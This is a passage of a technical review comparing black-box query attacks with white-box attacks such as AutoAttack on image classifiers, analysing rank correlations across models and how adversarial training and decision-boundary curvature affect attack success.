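The other two columns avoid this problem because AutoAttack contains neither attack. SignFlip separates the same two groups but orders the last four models differently. TREMBA ranks every pair of models in the same order as AutoAttack except Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L. TREMBA's larger perturbation budget produces more successes, which makes the models easier to tell apart, but it also means comparing white-box results at 4/255 with query results at 16/255.

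At 4/255, the attacks that make many queries (Square, SignFlip and TREMBA) all fooled ResNet-18 more often than ResNet-50, which also matches AutoAttack's ranking of the two models. The other 11 attacks, which depend mainly or entirely on substitutes, all fooled ResNet-50 more often. Most of them used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute, and its similarity to the target may have mattered more than the target's greater boundary distance.

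### The ensemble that broke the pattern

One of the nine models, which combines a robust Swin-L with an ordinary ConvNeXtV2-L, ranked second on the leaderboard. AutoAttack fooled it on 25.48% of images, the lowest rate of the nine, but BASES fooled it on 4.77%, more than any other model, including ResNet-18.

Djilani and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary half of the ensemble. The substitutes were also ordinary models, so changes that fooled them often fooled that half too. A further experiment repeated the attacks with robust substitutes, which makes it possible to test this explanation. The table compares BASES with MI-FGSM, a gradient attack with momentum that runs entirely on a substitute.

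| Target | AutoAttack | MI-FGSM, ordinary substitute | MI-FGSM, robust substitute | BASES, ordinary substitutes | BASES, robust substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.53% | 0.98% | 12.44% | 2.36% | 11.95% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 25.95% | 0.60% | 9.67% | 1.16% | 12.02% |
| Swin-L | 25.98% | 0.51% | 8.94% | 1.26% | 12.55% |
| Ensemble | 25.48% | 2.00% | 7.59% | 4.77% | 11.77% |

Switching from ordinary to robust substitutes changes the ensemble from the easiest of the four targets to the hardest under both attacks. We would expect this if the ensemble was easy to fool because it resembled the ordinary substitutes.

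Results from another attack, LGV, support the same explanation. Before attacking, LGV retrains its substitute for a few passes at a high learning rate. As a side effect, this reduced a robust substitute's accuracy under AutoAttack to 0%, in effect making it an ordinary model again. LGV then fooled the ensemble on 4.9% of images, compared with 2.78% for ResNet-18 and about 1.6% for each of the other two.

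The exception also shrinks as the perturbation budget grows. At 16/255 with ordinary substitutes, BASES fooled the ensemble on 10.12% of images, below the 13.43% for ResNet-18 but still about twice the 4.79% for Swin-L.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch between ordinary and robust models. In one of their tests, the best substitute for attacking an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was an adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B, which worked better than an ordinary ResNet-50. They found that robust models were most sensitive to spatial frequencies in the image that ordinary models largely ignored, so a change designed for one kind of model tended to miss the frequencies that most affected the other.

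An attacker who chooses a better substitute can therefore need far fewer queries. With robust substitutes, BASES fooled Swin-L on 12.55% of images in about 20 rounds, while Square fooled it on 8.65% with up to 1,000 queries. The comparison favours BASES because its substitutes included Swin-B, a smaller model from the same series as the target. An attacker on a hosted service may not have a substitute that similar to the target.

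*TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark, addresses this problem for attacks that combine several substitutes with a few queries. It argues that earlier evaluations overstated the strength of these attacks because researchers paid too little attention to the choice of substitutes and to robust targets. It also asks whether these attacks need to query the target at all. The BASES results on the robust ResNet-50 raise the same doubt, since doubling the rounds added only 0.29 percentage points.

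### Query counts on defended models

*RobustBlack* reports how many images each attack fooled within a limit. Zheng and colleagues also counted queries, in targeted attacks on ImageNet with an L∞ budget of 0.03 (about 7.7/255) and a limit of 100,000 queries. They found that adversarial training greatly reduced the success rate, but successful attacks needed about as many queries as those on an ordinary ResNet-50.

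The reported averages cover only successful attacks, so adversarial training may still increase the number of queries an attacker needs. Several of the decision-based attacks, including QEBA, succeeded on around 40% of images against the defended models. If every failure uses the full query limit, failures add 150,000 queries per success at that rate, compared with about 5,300 at a 95% success rate. An attacker who gives up early on unpromising images would use fewer queries.

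Success rates varied widely between attacks. OPT and Sign-OPT, two decision-based attacks that estimate gradients, often failed to fool the defended models on even one image. SignFlip and RayS, which use random search, succeeded on more than 70% of images. MCG, the best score-based attack, uses substitute models, and its success rate was only 10 to 15% lower on the defended models than on an ordinary ResNet-50. Testing with OPT alone would make the defended models seem almost impossible to fool by queries.

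SignFlip fooled the robust ResNet-50 in *RobustBlack* on 4.29% of images, but its success rate in the second study was more than 70%. The second study allowed a hundred times as many queries and almost twice the perturbation budget, which should help the attacker a great deal, although its targeted goal was harder. One of its two adversarially trained models had also been trained against changes of only 1/255, so it had little protection at 0.03. Even so, 70% is surprisingly high for a targeted attack on a robust model, and it is hard to judge without a targeted white-box result on the same networks. The limit of 1,000 queries probably explains much of SignFlip's low success rate in *RobustBlack*.

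Zheng and colleagues also tested defences that act when the model answers a query. One, RND, adds random noise to each input. It mainly increased the number of queries and only slightly reduced the success rate, whereas adversarial training appeared to do the reverse. Another, AAA, misdirects attackers by altering the scores the model returns. It sharply cut the success rates of score-based attacks but offers no protection against decision-based ones.

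### Can AutoAttack stand in for a query attack?

Djilani and colleagues conclude that their results support AutoAttack as a benchmark for black-box robustness. For adversarially trained models, a high AutoAttack ranking is good evidence of resistance to query attacks. If AutoAttack finds nearly every adversarial example within the perturbation budget, no other attack at that budget can succeed much more often, however many queries it makes. The ensemble is consistent with this. BASES fooled the ensemble unusually often for its rank, but even with robust substitutes, BASES's success rate was less than half of AutoAttack's 25.48%.

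AutoAttack is less useful for predicting how far below that ceiling a particular query attack will fall. Square's success rate was 41% of AutoAttack's on ResNet-18 and about a third on the four most robust models. These ratios apply to 1,000 queries on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues' near-tie on CIFAR-10 at 20,000 queries suggests that they would rise with a higher limit.

The choice of models also made the two measures more likely to agree. All nine came from a leaderboard that ranks models by AutoAttack, and all relied at least partly on adversarial training, which mainly moves the boundary farther away. Djilani and colleagues leave randomised defences and those that obscure gradients to future work. These defences are the most likely to make the two measures disagree, so the study supports using AutoAttack as a stand-in only on models similar to those it tested.

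Their explanation of why Square does worse against the strongest models is also doubtful. They suggest that heavy data augmentation gives those models a boundary unlike the substitute's, but Square doesn't use a substitute. A simpler explanation is that fewer images lie within 4/255 of the boundary, and those that do tend to lie closer to that limit, where a query attacker has to find the direction more precisely. The second part would also explain why Square's success fell by 58% between ResNet-18 and ConvNeXt-L while AutoAttack's fell by 49%. Checking this would require each image's distance from the boundary and the number of queries it needed.

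## How strongly do the two measures correlate across models?

Published correlations range from about zero to almost one, depending on which models the researchers compared. Models rank in nearly the same order under query attacks and white-box attacks when they differ widely in robustness and the white-box attack works properly on all of them. The two rankings have little in common among undefended networks.

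The Pearson correlation measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line, from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising one:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

The Spearman correlation, used earlier to compare rank orders, is the Pearson correlation calculated on ranks, so uneven gaps between the models don't affect it. The studies behind the next two comparisons published figures for each model but no coefficients, so the coefficients were calculated from those figures for this report.

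### Sixteen ImageNet models

Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison in *ROBIC*. They attacked 16 ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 pictures, once using the weights and once using only label queries. They measured the change to each picture by its root mean square, which is the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of colour values. A change of 1 therefore means that a typical colour value moved by one step on the 0–255 scale.

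For each model, they plotted accuracy against the largest change allowed and found that it fell roughly exponentially:

accuracy at D = (accuracy at 0) × e^(−λD).

This curve fitted the data with an average R² of 99%. Each model is summarized by its half-distortion, ln 2 / λ, which is the size of the change that halves the model's original accuracy. A larger half-distortion means a more robust model.

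The white-box attack, BP, follows the gradient in growing steps until the model misclassifies the image, then shrinks the change while keeping the image misclassified. On one test network, PGD and another standard gradient attack reached the same half-distortion as BP when given enough gradient computations, so the white-box figure probably depends little on the choice of attack.

The query attack was SurFree, which uses only the model's predicted labels. It starts from a misclassified image, picks a random direction perpendicular to the line back to the original, and searches along a semicircle in the plane containing both. If the boundary is flat, the boundary point closest to the original in that plane lies on the semicircle. SurFree doesn't estimate which way the boundary faces, so it avoids the queries HopSkipJump uses for that estimate.

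Maho and colleagues gave SurFree 5,000 queries per picture because it had stopped improving on the test network by 3,000. The query column below therefore shows how close one attack can get to the original picture before it stops improving, rather than how many queries it needs. This avoids censored query counts, but a different attack might rank the models differently. GeoDA and QEBA were still improving at 5,000 queries, although SurFree had found much smaller changes to the pictures by then.

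| Model | Accuracy | White-box half-distortion | Query half-distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualPathNetworks 68b | 83.8% | 0.08 | 3.82 |
| MobileNetV2 | 80.1% | 0.09 | 2.90 |
| VGG16 | 74.9% | 0.09 | 2.44 |
| ResNet50 (torchvision) | 77.9% | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| RegNetY 032 | 85.8% | 0.11 | 4.94 |
| MixNet Large | 84.2% | 0.12 | 2.96 |
| SEResNeXt50 | 85.9% | 0.12 | 5.01 |
| CSPResNeXt50 | 84.6% | 0.13 | 4.48 |
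| ReXNet 200 | 85.4% | 0.14 | 3.89 |
| EfficientNet EdgeTPU Small | 82.8% | 0.15 | 3.16 |
| ResNet50 (timm) | 80.5% | 0.15 | 4.35 |
| EfficientNet | 82.8% | 0.17 | 3.56 |
| AlexNet | 56.8% | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| EfficientNet NoisyStudent | 82.7% | 0.19 | 2.37 |
| EfficientNet AdvProp | 84.3% | 0.31 | 4.35 |
| ResNet50, adversarially trained | 60.8% | 2.56 | 9.88 |

The last model has by far the largest value in both columns. The AdvProp model also saw adversarial examples in training, but as a way to improve its ordinary accuracy. These are the correlations with and without the two models:

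| Models included | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Without the adversarially trained ResNet50 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Without AdvProp as well | −0.22 | −0.16 |

One of the 16 models, the adversarially trained ResNet50, accounts for almost all of the Pearson correlation. The Spearman correlation is low even with this model included, because it uses only the model's rank, which is first on both measures, and ignores how far ahead it is.

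Maho and colleagues concluded that one kind of robustness does not imply the other, and described their plot of the two columns as showing a negative correlation. They named VGG16 as an exception because it is weak on both measures, and AdvProp because it does well on both. The correlation in their table is negative only when both models trained on adversarial examples are excluded, and even then it is weak. If the remaining 14 models were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the Pearson correlation would run from about −0.67 to 0.35. With AdvProp included (15 models), it would run from −0.47 to 0.56. Samples this small can't distinguish a moderate positive relation from a moderate negative one.

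The sign of the correlation can also depend on a couple of models. AlexNet and NoisyStudent tie for the second-highest white-box distortion among the 15 models but have the two lowest query distortions. Leaving them out raises the Spearman correlation from −0.04 to 0.37. There is no good reason to exclude them, but the change shows that the exact coefficient means little.

The table also lets us compare models that share an architecture. The three ResNet50s differ only in training, and they rank in the same order under both attacks. The four EfficientNets also share an architecture, according to Maho and colleagues. Three of them rank in the same order on both measures, but NoisyStudent comes second on one and last on the other. These groups are too small to prove much, since two rankings of three models match by chance one time in six.

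### Distance, search and ordinary accuracy

Maho and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the mismatch. In their discussion, they suggest that white-box distortion reflects how close natural images lie to the decision boundary, while black-box distortion reflects how complex the boundary is. Their conclusion reverses this, linking black-box distortion to distance and white-box distortion to curvature. The first explanation fits their experiments better, because three different white-box attacks found the same distance, which suggests that they had come close to the shortest path across the boundary.

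But black-box distortion can't reflect complexity alone. In the earlier flat-boundary case, a query attack reaches a distance equal to the boundary distance multiplied by a factor for search difficulty. If that factor were the same for every model, the two columns would be perfectly correlated. In the table, the ratio of query distortion to white-box distortion runs from 11 for AlexNet to 48 for DualPathNetworks, so search difficulty seems to vary about fourfold among the ordinary models. Their white-box distortions also vary about fourfold, or 2.4-fold excluding AdvProp.

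A simple model shows what this does to the correlation. Suppose that the logarithms of boundary distance and search difficulty vary independently across models, with standard deviations s and t. The logarithm of query distortion is their sum, and its correlation with the logarithm of boundary distance is

s / √(s² + t²).

If the models' distances and search difficulty vary equally, the correlation is 0.71. If the distances vary only a third as much, it falls to 0.32. A real relation between two quantities is hard to see in a sample where one of them hardly varies, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. Adding the adversarially trained ResNet50 widens the range of white-box distortions from fourfold to 32-fold, which is why the Pearson correlation jumps. The true relation may therefore be stronger than the correlation among the 15 models suggests, but a correlation that depends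 on one extreme model isn't a reliable estimate of its strength.

Restriction of range may not be the whole explanation, because query distortion correlates strongly with ordinary accuracy across the 15 models (Spearman correlation 0.84), while white-box distortion does not (0.01). Half-distortion already allows for a model's starting accuracy, so its definition doesn't directly cause this. One possible reason is that SurFree's changes are far from the most harmful direction and so behave partly like random noise, which more accurate networks may tolerate better. Maho and colleagues did not test this.

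Sun tests the role of boundary shape more directly, by estimating the boundary's curvature from label queries and comparing it with robust accuracy. Near the original image, the average log-curvature was 3.24 for an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, and 0.59, 0.80 and 0.17 for three adversarially trained ones, listed from least to most robust. Among the robust models, a flatter boundary did not always mean higher robustness, although Sun concludes that curvature also tracks the exact degree of robustness. The most robust ImageNet model had the flattest boundary, but the least robust of the three had a flatter boundary than the middle one. Among three CIFAR-10 models trained for L2 robustness, the one with 78.80% robust accuracy had a flatter boundary than the one with 83.68% at every distance measured.

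Sun also warns against using curvature to predict how quickly an attack will succeed. Untargeted attacks meet a flatter boundary than targeted attacks do, yet most untargeted attacks make faster progress.

### Eight CIFAR-10 models

Dong and colleagues tested a much more varied group of eight CIFAR-10 models, one undefended and seven with different defences. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 8/255 and the median, over all pictures, of the smallest L∞ change that made the attack succeed. Colour values run from 0 to 1. BIM is the white-box attack, and the other two attacks see the model's scores and make up to 20,000 queries.

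| Model | Defence | BIM accuracy | NES accuracy | NATTACK accuracy | BIM median change | NES median change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Res-56 | none | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| DeepDefense | penalty on small boundary distances | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| JPEG | compresses the input | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| ADP | three deliberately dissimilar networks | 12.2% | 12.1% | 2.4% | 0.008 | 0.007 |
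| RSE | random noise inside the network | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% | 0.018 | 0.293 |
| Convex | training for a certificate | 34.3% | 44.0% | 33.1% | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| PGD-AT | adversarial training | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% | 0.030 | 0.048 |
| TRADES | adversarial training | 56.8% | 66.7% | 55.8% | 0.037 | 0.055 |

Dong and colleagues adapted the white-box attack when a defence made the gradient random or unusable, either by averaging the gradient or by substituting an approximate one. The BIM column should therefore be a fairer estimate of robustness than an unmodified attack would give.

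| BIM compared with NES | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all eight | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy, without RSE | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Median change, all eight | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| Median change, without RSE | 0.98 | 0.85 |

RSE ranks fourth by accuracy under BIM but first under NES. Dong and colleagues think its random outputs make the attacker's gradient estimates useless. Both attacks rank the other seven models in the same order, including one tie.

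Including RSE, an outlier, lowers the Pearson correlation of median changes from 0.98 to 0.30, whereas the outlier in the ImageNet table created a high correlation. RSE lowers the correlation of accuracies less because accuracy can't exceed 100%, while its median change under NES is more than five times the next largest. Both comparisons use the same models, attacks and runs, so the choice between accuracy and median change can by itself determine whether a study reports a strong or weak relation.

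The correlation also depends on the query attack. NATTACK learns a distribution of changes likely to fool the model instead of estimating a gradient. It cut RSE's accuracy to 48.6%, which put TRADES back in first place and gave a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with BIM over all eight models. SPSA, a score-based attack similar to NES, gave the same correlation as NES, 0.86.

The high coefficients also depend on how the researchers chose the models. BIM accuracy ranges from 0% to 56.8%, and most gaps between models are too wide for modest differences in search difficulty to reverse their order. But with only eight models, a confidence interval around the 0.86 coefficient would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.97.

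Dong and colleagues repeated the tests on eight ImageNet models with a perturbation budget of 16/255, reporting the results mainly as curves. The best model again depended on the type of attack. An adversarially trained network called FD was the most robust to white-box attacks, while two randomised defences usually had the highest accuracy under query attacks.

### Accuracy as the queries increase

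A single accuracy figure doesn't show how quickly an attack succeeds, so Dong and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the number of gradient steps or queries, with the perturbation budget fixed at 8/255 for the L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under the score-based attacks fell as the number of queries grew, but RSE resisted them well, especially NES and SPSA.

They argue that these curves show a kind of resistance that the final figure does not. If one model falls to zero accuracy after 100 attack steps and another after 10, they call the first more resistant, although both end up with no robust accuracy.

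The argument makes sense for an attacker who pays for each query. A curve of accuracy against steps or queries might also separate models with the same final accuracy. For example, Res-56 and DeepDefense both have 0% accuracy under BIM and NES, but the median change needed to fool Res-56 is twice as large under each attack.

But the number of steps depends partly on the attacker's settings. In most of these experiments BIM moved by 0.15ε per step, so it could cross the budget in about seven steps, and a smaller step would have made every model look more resistant. Needing more steps also doesn't protect a model from an attacker who is willing to continue. If a study ranks models by how fast accuracy falls on one measure and by final accuracy on the other, some disagreement will come from comparing different statistics.

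### Twenty-five defended models

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, has a larger table covering 25 defended CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8/255. It reports accuracy separately for each component attack, so the white-box and query results do not overlap. The query attack is Square with 5,000 queries. The stronger of the two white-box attacks considered here is targeted APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries nine wrong classes in turn. Its loss stays the same when all the model's scores are multiplied by a constant.

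Across all 25 models, the Spearman correlation between accuracy under targeted APGD and accuracy under Square is only 0.26, again calculated from the published figures. This is surprisingly low, and restriction of range can't explain it, because the models' accuracy under the white-box attack ranges from 0% to 59.5%.

A minority of the defences seem to explain this. The table also lists the robust accuracy that each defence's inventors reported. AutoAttack's estimate was within 6 percentage points of that figure for 16 models. For the other nine, it was at least 11 points lower, so the inventors' own tests had missed many adversarial examples.

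| Models | Number | Spearman, targeted APGD and Square |
|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 0.26 |
| Original figure within 6 points of AutoAttack's | 16 | 0.98 |
| Original figure at least 11 points too high | 9 | 0.08 |

Among the 16 models whose reported robustness held up, the two rankings are almost identical. These models' accuracies under targeted APGD run from 33.7% to 59.5%, a much narrower range than in the full set, so the high correlation doesn't come from one or two extreme models. Among the other nine, the rankings are nearly unrelated. One of those nine kept 71.4% accuracy under Square, the highest of all 25, but only 0.5% under targeted APGD.

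This split was made after the results were known, so the 0.98 may somewhat overstate the correlation. The split still suggests a practical test, which is to compare estimates of a model's robustness from different white-box attacks. If the estimates are similar, the model's rank under query attack is likely to agree with its white-box rank, but if they differ widely, the query ranking may be badly misleading.

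The Spearman correlation with Square over all 25 models rises to 0.50 when APGD uses the usual cross-entropy loss instead, which makes it a weaker attack. On one defence, this version left 69.6% accuracy and Square left 66.8%, while targeted APGD left 29.7%. The first two attacks agree on that model because both missed most of its adversarial examples. A high correlation between a query attack and a white-box attack therefore does not by itself show that either measures true robustness.

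Even a good white-box test ranks models somewhat differently when its budget or test images change. *GREAT Score* (2023) reports a Spearman correlation of 0.95 between AutoAttack's rankings of CIFAR-10 models at two different budgets, but only 0.6 between its rankings on real test images and on generated ones. A correlation of about 0.9 between a query attack and a white-box attack may therefore be close to the highest to expect when their budgets differ.

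### Larger groups of undefended models

In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested far more networks than any of these studies: all 6,466 distinct designs in a standard catalogue of small image classifiers, each trained in the ordinary way. They used three gradient attacks and Square at 5,000 queries. The networks' rankings agreed better between different budgets of the same attack than between different attacks, and Jung and colleagues concluded that some designs are more vulnerable to particular attacks.

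One of their experiments comes close to a direct test. They used four automatic search methods to choose designs, first by ordinary accuracy and then by accuracy under FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, at a budget of 1/255. The figures below are averages over 100 runs, and each arrow shows the change from choosing by ordinary accuracy to choosing by FGSM accuracy.

| Search method | Ordinary accuracy | PGD accuracy | APGD accuracy | Square accuracy |
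|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANANAS | 94.21 → 93.52% | 41.10 → 45.59% | 18.62 → 20.72% | 68.69 → 68.01% |
| Local search | 94.65 → 93.86% | 41.17 → 48.27% | 18.74 → 23.18% | 69.59 → 69.47% |
| Random search | 94.22 → 93.57% | 40.09 → 46.15% | 17.84 → 20.93% | 68.40 → 68.44% |
| Regularized evolution | 94.53 → 93.77% | 40.23 → 47.99% | 18.11 → 22.59% | 68.92 → 69.20% |

Choosing designs for white-box robustness raised accuracy under PGD, a gradient attack, by 4 to 8 points but barely changed accuracy under Square, a query attack. The designs also lost 0.7 to 0.8 points of ordinary accuracy, which may have hidden part of the gain under Square, but that gain was tiny even after allowing for the loss. Undefended networks can therefore improve by several points against a gradient attack without making a query attack noticeably less successful.

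A follow-up study, *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024), adversarially trained the designs from the same catalogue. It includes no query attacks, but it shows how much the training method can affect agreement between two attacks. At a budget of 8/255, the FGSM and PGD rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.998 among the adversarially trained networks and 0.487 among the ordinary ones. Both attacks use gradients, so the lower correlation can't be due to a lack of access to the weights. A likely cause is that PGD leaves most ordinary networks with almost no accuracy at this budget, as BIM did with Res-56, so small differences in accuracy determine their ranking.

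The two robustness measures can correlate almost perfectly across models largely because both reflect how well each network learned its task. Among the adversarially trained networks, PGD accuracy also had a correlation of 0.985 with ordinary accuracy. The catalogue includes designs that learn poorly, and those do badly on every test.

The correlation can't be computed when a white-box attack fools every model on every picture, because the white-box results don't vary and the denominator of the formula is zero. Zheng and colleagues came close to this case with undefended ImageNet models, since none of the 12 networks they tested could resist white-box gradient attacks. Query attacks did distinguish between undefended networks, and needed more queries to fool ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16. The query ranking varied by attack, and the older Inception-V3 was sometimes the hardest to fool.

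*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) reports better agreement. Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, were more robust than convolutional networks under a wide range of white-box attacks, and query attacks showed a similar trend. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, explain that two earlier comparisons reached opposite conclusions about transformers because they used different perturbation budgets. A budget small enough that every model still gets some pictures right can reveal differences that don't appear at a larger one.

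Liu and colleagues tested 55 ImageNet models, both ordinary and adversarially trained, and plotted accuracy over a range of budgets. This collection would be well suited to settling the question, but they used only white-box attacks and attacks prepared on substitute models, and left out the query attacks that Dong and colleagues had included in the smaller 2019 predecessor. The broadest comparison on recent ImageNet models that does include query attacks is still by Djilani and colleagues. It covers seven single models, all adversarially trained.

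## Does adversarial training raise query cost as much as it raises white-box distance?

After adversarial training, a white-box attacker needs a much larger change to the input to fool a model. A query attacker also ends up with a larger change after a given number of queries, but the increase is smaller. Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai (2021) argue in *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* that this is because adversarial training flattens the decision boundary as well as moving it away from the data, and a flat boundary is easier to search.

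The flattening is well documented, but how much it helps query attackers is much less certain. These attacks start far from the original image, which alone could produce much of the difference. The number of queries can also increase greatly even when the distance increases only modestly.

### How the boundary gets flatter

The curvature of a circle is one divided by its radius, so a tight bend has high curvature and a straight line has none. A decision boundary in many dimensions can bend by a different amount in each direction. Let S again be the best wrong score minus the correct score, so that S = 0 on the boundary. Ignoring its sign, the curvature in a direction v of length one that runs along the boundary is

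vᵀHv / ‖∇S‖,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of S, which describes how fast the gradient changes. Rescaling the scores changes H but not the boundary, so a small H doesn't prove that the boundary is flat.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, trained ordinary ResNet-18 networks for another 10 to 20 passes on adversarial examples. They measured the second derivatives of the loss at 100 test images and found that these shrank sharply after the extra training. They also plotted slices through the decision regions, which, unlike the derivatives, show the boundary itself, and the regions looked flatter and larger.

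A flatter loss also makes simple gradient attacks nearly as effective as elaborate ones. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under a single gradient step and 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. With the extra training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The gradient at the original image pointed in nearly the right direction, so recomputing it at each step helped little.

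The flattening is also part of what moves the boundary away. Suppose the loss has to rise by c before the label changes, its gradient has length g, and its largest second derivative in any direction is ν. If the loss is quadratic near the image, the smallest successful change has a length of at least

(g/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

With c = g = 1, this is 0.5 when ν = 4 and approaches 1 as ν falls to zero. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained networks to have low curvature instead of training them on adversarial examples. A ResNet-18 trained this way kept 36.3% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training. Flattening a network also makes it more robust, so the two effects are hard to study separately.

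Later measurements also found lower curvature after robust training. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), a normalised measure of curvature fell by more than three orders of magnitude. The most direct evidence is in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), where Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues computed the curvature of the boundary itself for two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design. For each of 50 test images, they used ten perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. The adversarially trained network had the flatter boundary, and the difference was greater near the images than far from them, and greater along the directions that led to a nearby boundary than along random ones.

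### The experiment on two ResNet-50s

Rahmati and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 300 ImageNet images that both models classified correctly. They used three decision-based attacks: HopSkipJump, GeoDA and the older Boundary Attack, which takes a random walk along the boundary towards the original image.

GeoDA relies on flatness more than the other two, because it moves straight from the original picture along the normal estimated at a boundary point. If the boundary were flat and the estimate exact, one round would find the closest adversarial example. On a curved boundary, the normal at a distant point is the wrong direction, so the attack needs more rounds.

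To compare the networks, they defined the robustness gain as

η = (size of the change that fools the trained network) / (size of the change that fools the ordinary one).

They measured it for the query attacks and for DeepFool, a white-box attack. DeepFool treats the scores as linear functions of the input, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats from there until the label changes. On 1,000 pictures, it gave these results:

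| | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 size of the change | 0.209 | 3.618 |
| Median iterations | 4 | 2 |
| Most iterations | 15 | 4 |

The robustness gain was about 17 under DeepFool. It was lower under the query attacks, and it rose as the attacker made more queries. The figures from Maho and colleagues show a similar gap. White-box attacks needed roughly 17 to 26 times the distortion, but query attacks needed only 2 to 4 times.

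Rahmati and colleagues conclude that adversarial training helps less when the attacker knows less about the model. GeoDA and HopSkipJump needed almost equal changes to fool the ordinary network, but GeoDA needed much smaller changes than HopSkipJump to fool the adversarially trained one. The researchers attribute this to the adversarially trained network's flatter decision boundary.

The adversarially trained network was still harder to fool than the ordinary one, requiring larger changes to the input at every number of queries.

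### The effect of the starting image

After a few queries, a decision-based attacker's best example is still close to the misclassified starting image on both networks, so the robustness gain is close to 1 regardless of the curvature.

A simple model shows how long this can last. Suppose the attack starts at a distance of 50 on both networks, and that both boundaries are equally easy to search. After some number of queries, the same share of the excess distance remains on each, where the excess is the starting distance minus the boundary distance. With DeepFool's figures as the boundary distances, the gain develops as follows:

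| Excess distance remaining | Ordinary | Trained | Robustness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 25.1 | 26.8 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 5.2 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| 1% | 0.71 | 4.08 | 5.8 |
| 0.1% | 0.26 | 3.66 | 14.2 |
| none | 0.209 | 3.618 | 17.3 |

The starting distance is invented but plausible. In the original GeoDA tests on an ordinary ResNet-50, Rahmati and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack had a median distance of 47.92 after 1,000 queries. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 1.85 for HopSkipJump and 1.06 for GeoDA. In the simple model, those two distances correspond to gains of about 2.8 and 4.2. So the gain can be far below 17, and rise with the number of queries, even when there is no difference in curvature.

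In this model, all the excess distance is left over from the start. In the flat-boundary formula, an imprecise direction multiplies both networks' distances by the same factor, so the gain would be 17 at any number of queries. Real attacks have both kinds of error, in proportions that change as the attack proceeds.

In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a decision-based attack called Prior-OPT on an ordinary ResNet-101, starting either from the best of 100 random directions or from an adversarial example prepared on a substitute model. The mean distances were 18.4 and 4.9 respectively after 1,000 queries, and 2.16 and 2.11 after 10,000, so the starting point made little difference by then. Prior-OPT uses a substitute model's gradients throughout, so attacks without that help probably depend on their starting image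 for longer.

After 10,000 queries or more, the starting image may explain less of the shortfall. But similar results from two starting images don't show that either attack has found the nearest part of the boundary. SurFree seemed to have stopped improving by 5,000 queries in Maho and colleagues' tests, but in *CGBA*'s tests, its median distance on an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 2.65 at 5,000 queries to 0.97 at 20,000. Stopping early overstates the change needed to fool the ordinary network, which makes the benefit of adversarial training look smaller.

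The gain therefore depends on how good the attack is. A better attack can keep shrinking the change needed to fool the ordinary network long after it has come close to the minimum on the adversarially trained one. This raises the ratio between the two and makes adversarial training look more effective, although neither model has changed.

### Does flatness help as well?

A flatter boundary could help a query attacker by making the normal easier to estimate at one boundary point, or by making the normals at different points agree, so that an estimate made far from the original picture remains useful. The first benefit is probably small, because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' tests with longer probes suggest that an ordinary network's boundary is already nearly flat in most random directions. Paiton and colleagues also found that ordinary and adversarially trained networks differ least in random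 directions, which is where HopSkipJump and GeoDA probe.

Agreement between normals is a more plausible advantage, but the timing doesn't fit this explanation well. If adversarial training flattens the boundary most near the images, the benefit should be greatest late in the attack, when the adversarial example is close to the original, but the robustness gain falls furthest short of 17 early on. Sun's estimates for ImageNet also suggest that the flattening is greatest near the images. Average log-curvature differed by 3.1 between an ordinary ResNet-50 and the most robust of three adversarially trained ones at distances of 30 to 40 from the original image, but by only 1.3 at distances of 70 to 80. But on CIFAR-10 the difference grew with distance for all three models trained for L2 robustness, so the pattern may not be general.

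These estimates come from targeted attacks, whereas GeoDA works only in untargeted ones. Sun found that the ordinary ImageNet network's boundary was much flatter in untargeted attacks, with an average log-curvature of −0.89 at distances of 30 to 40, compared with 3.24 in targeted attacks. The ordinary network's boundary may therefore already have been flat enough for GeoDA, which would leave adversarial training less room to help.

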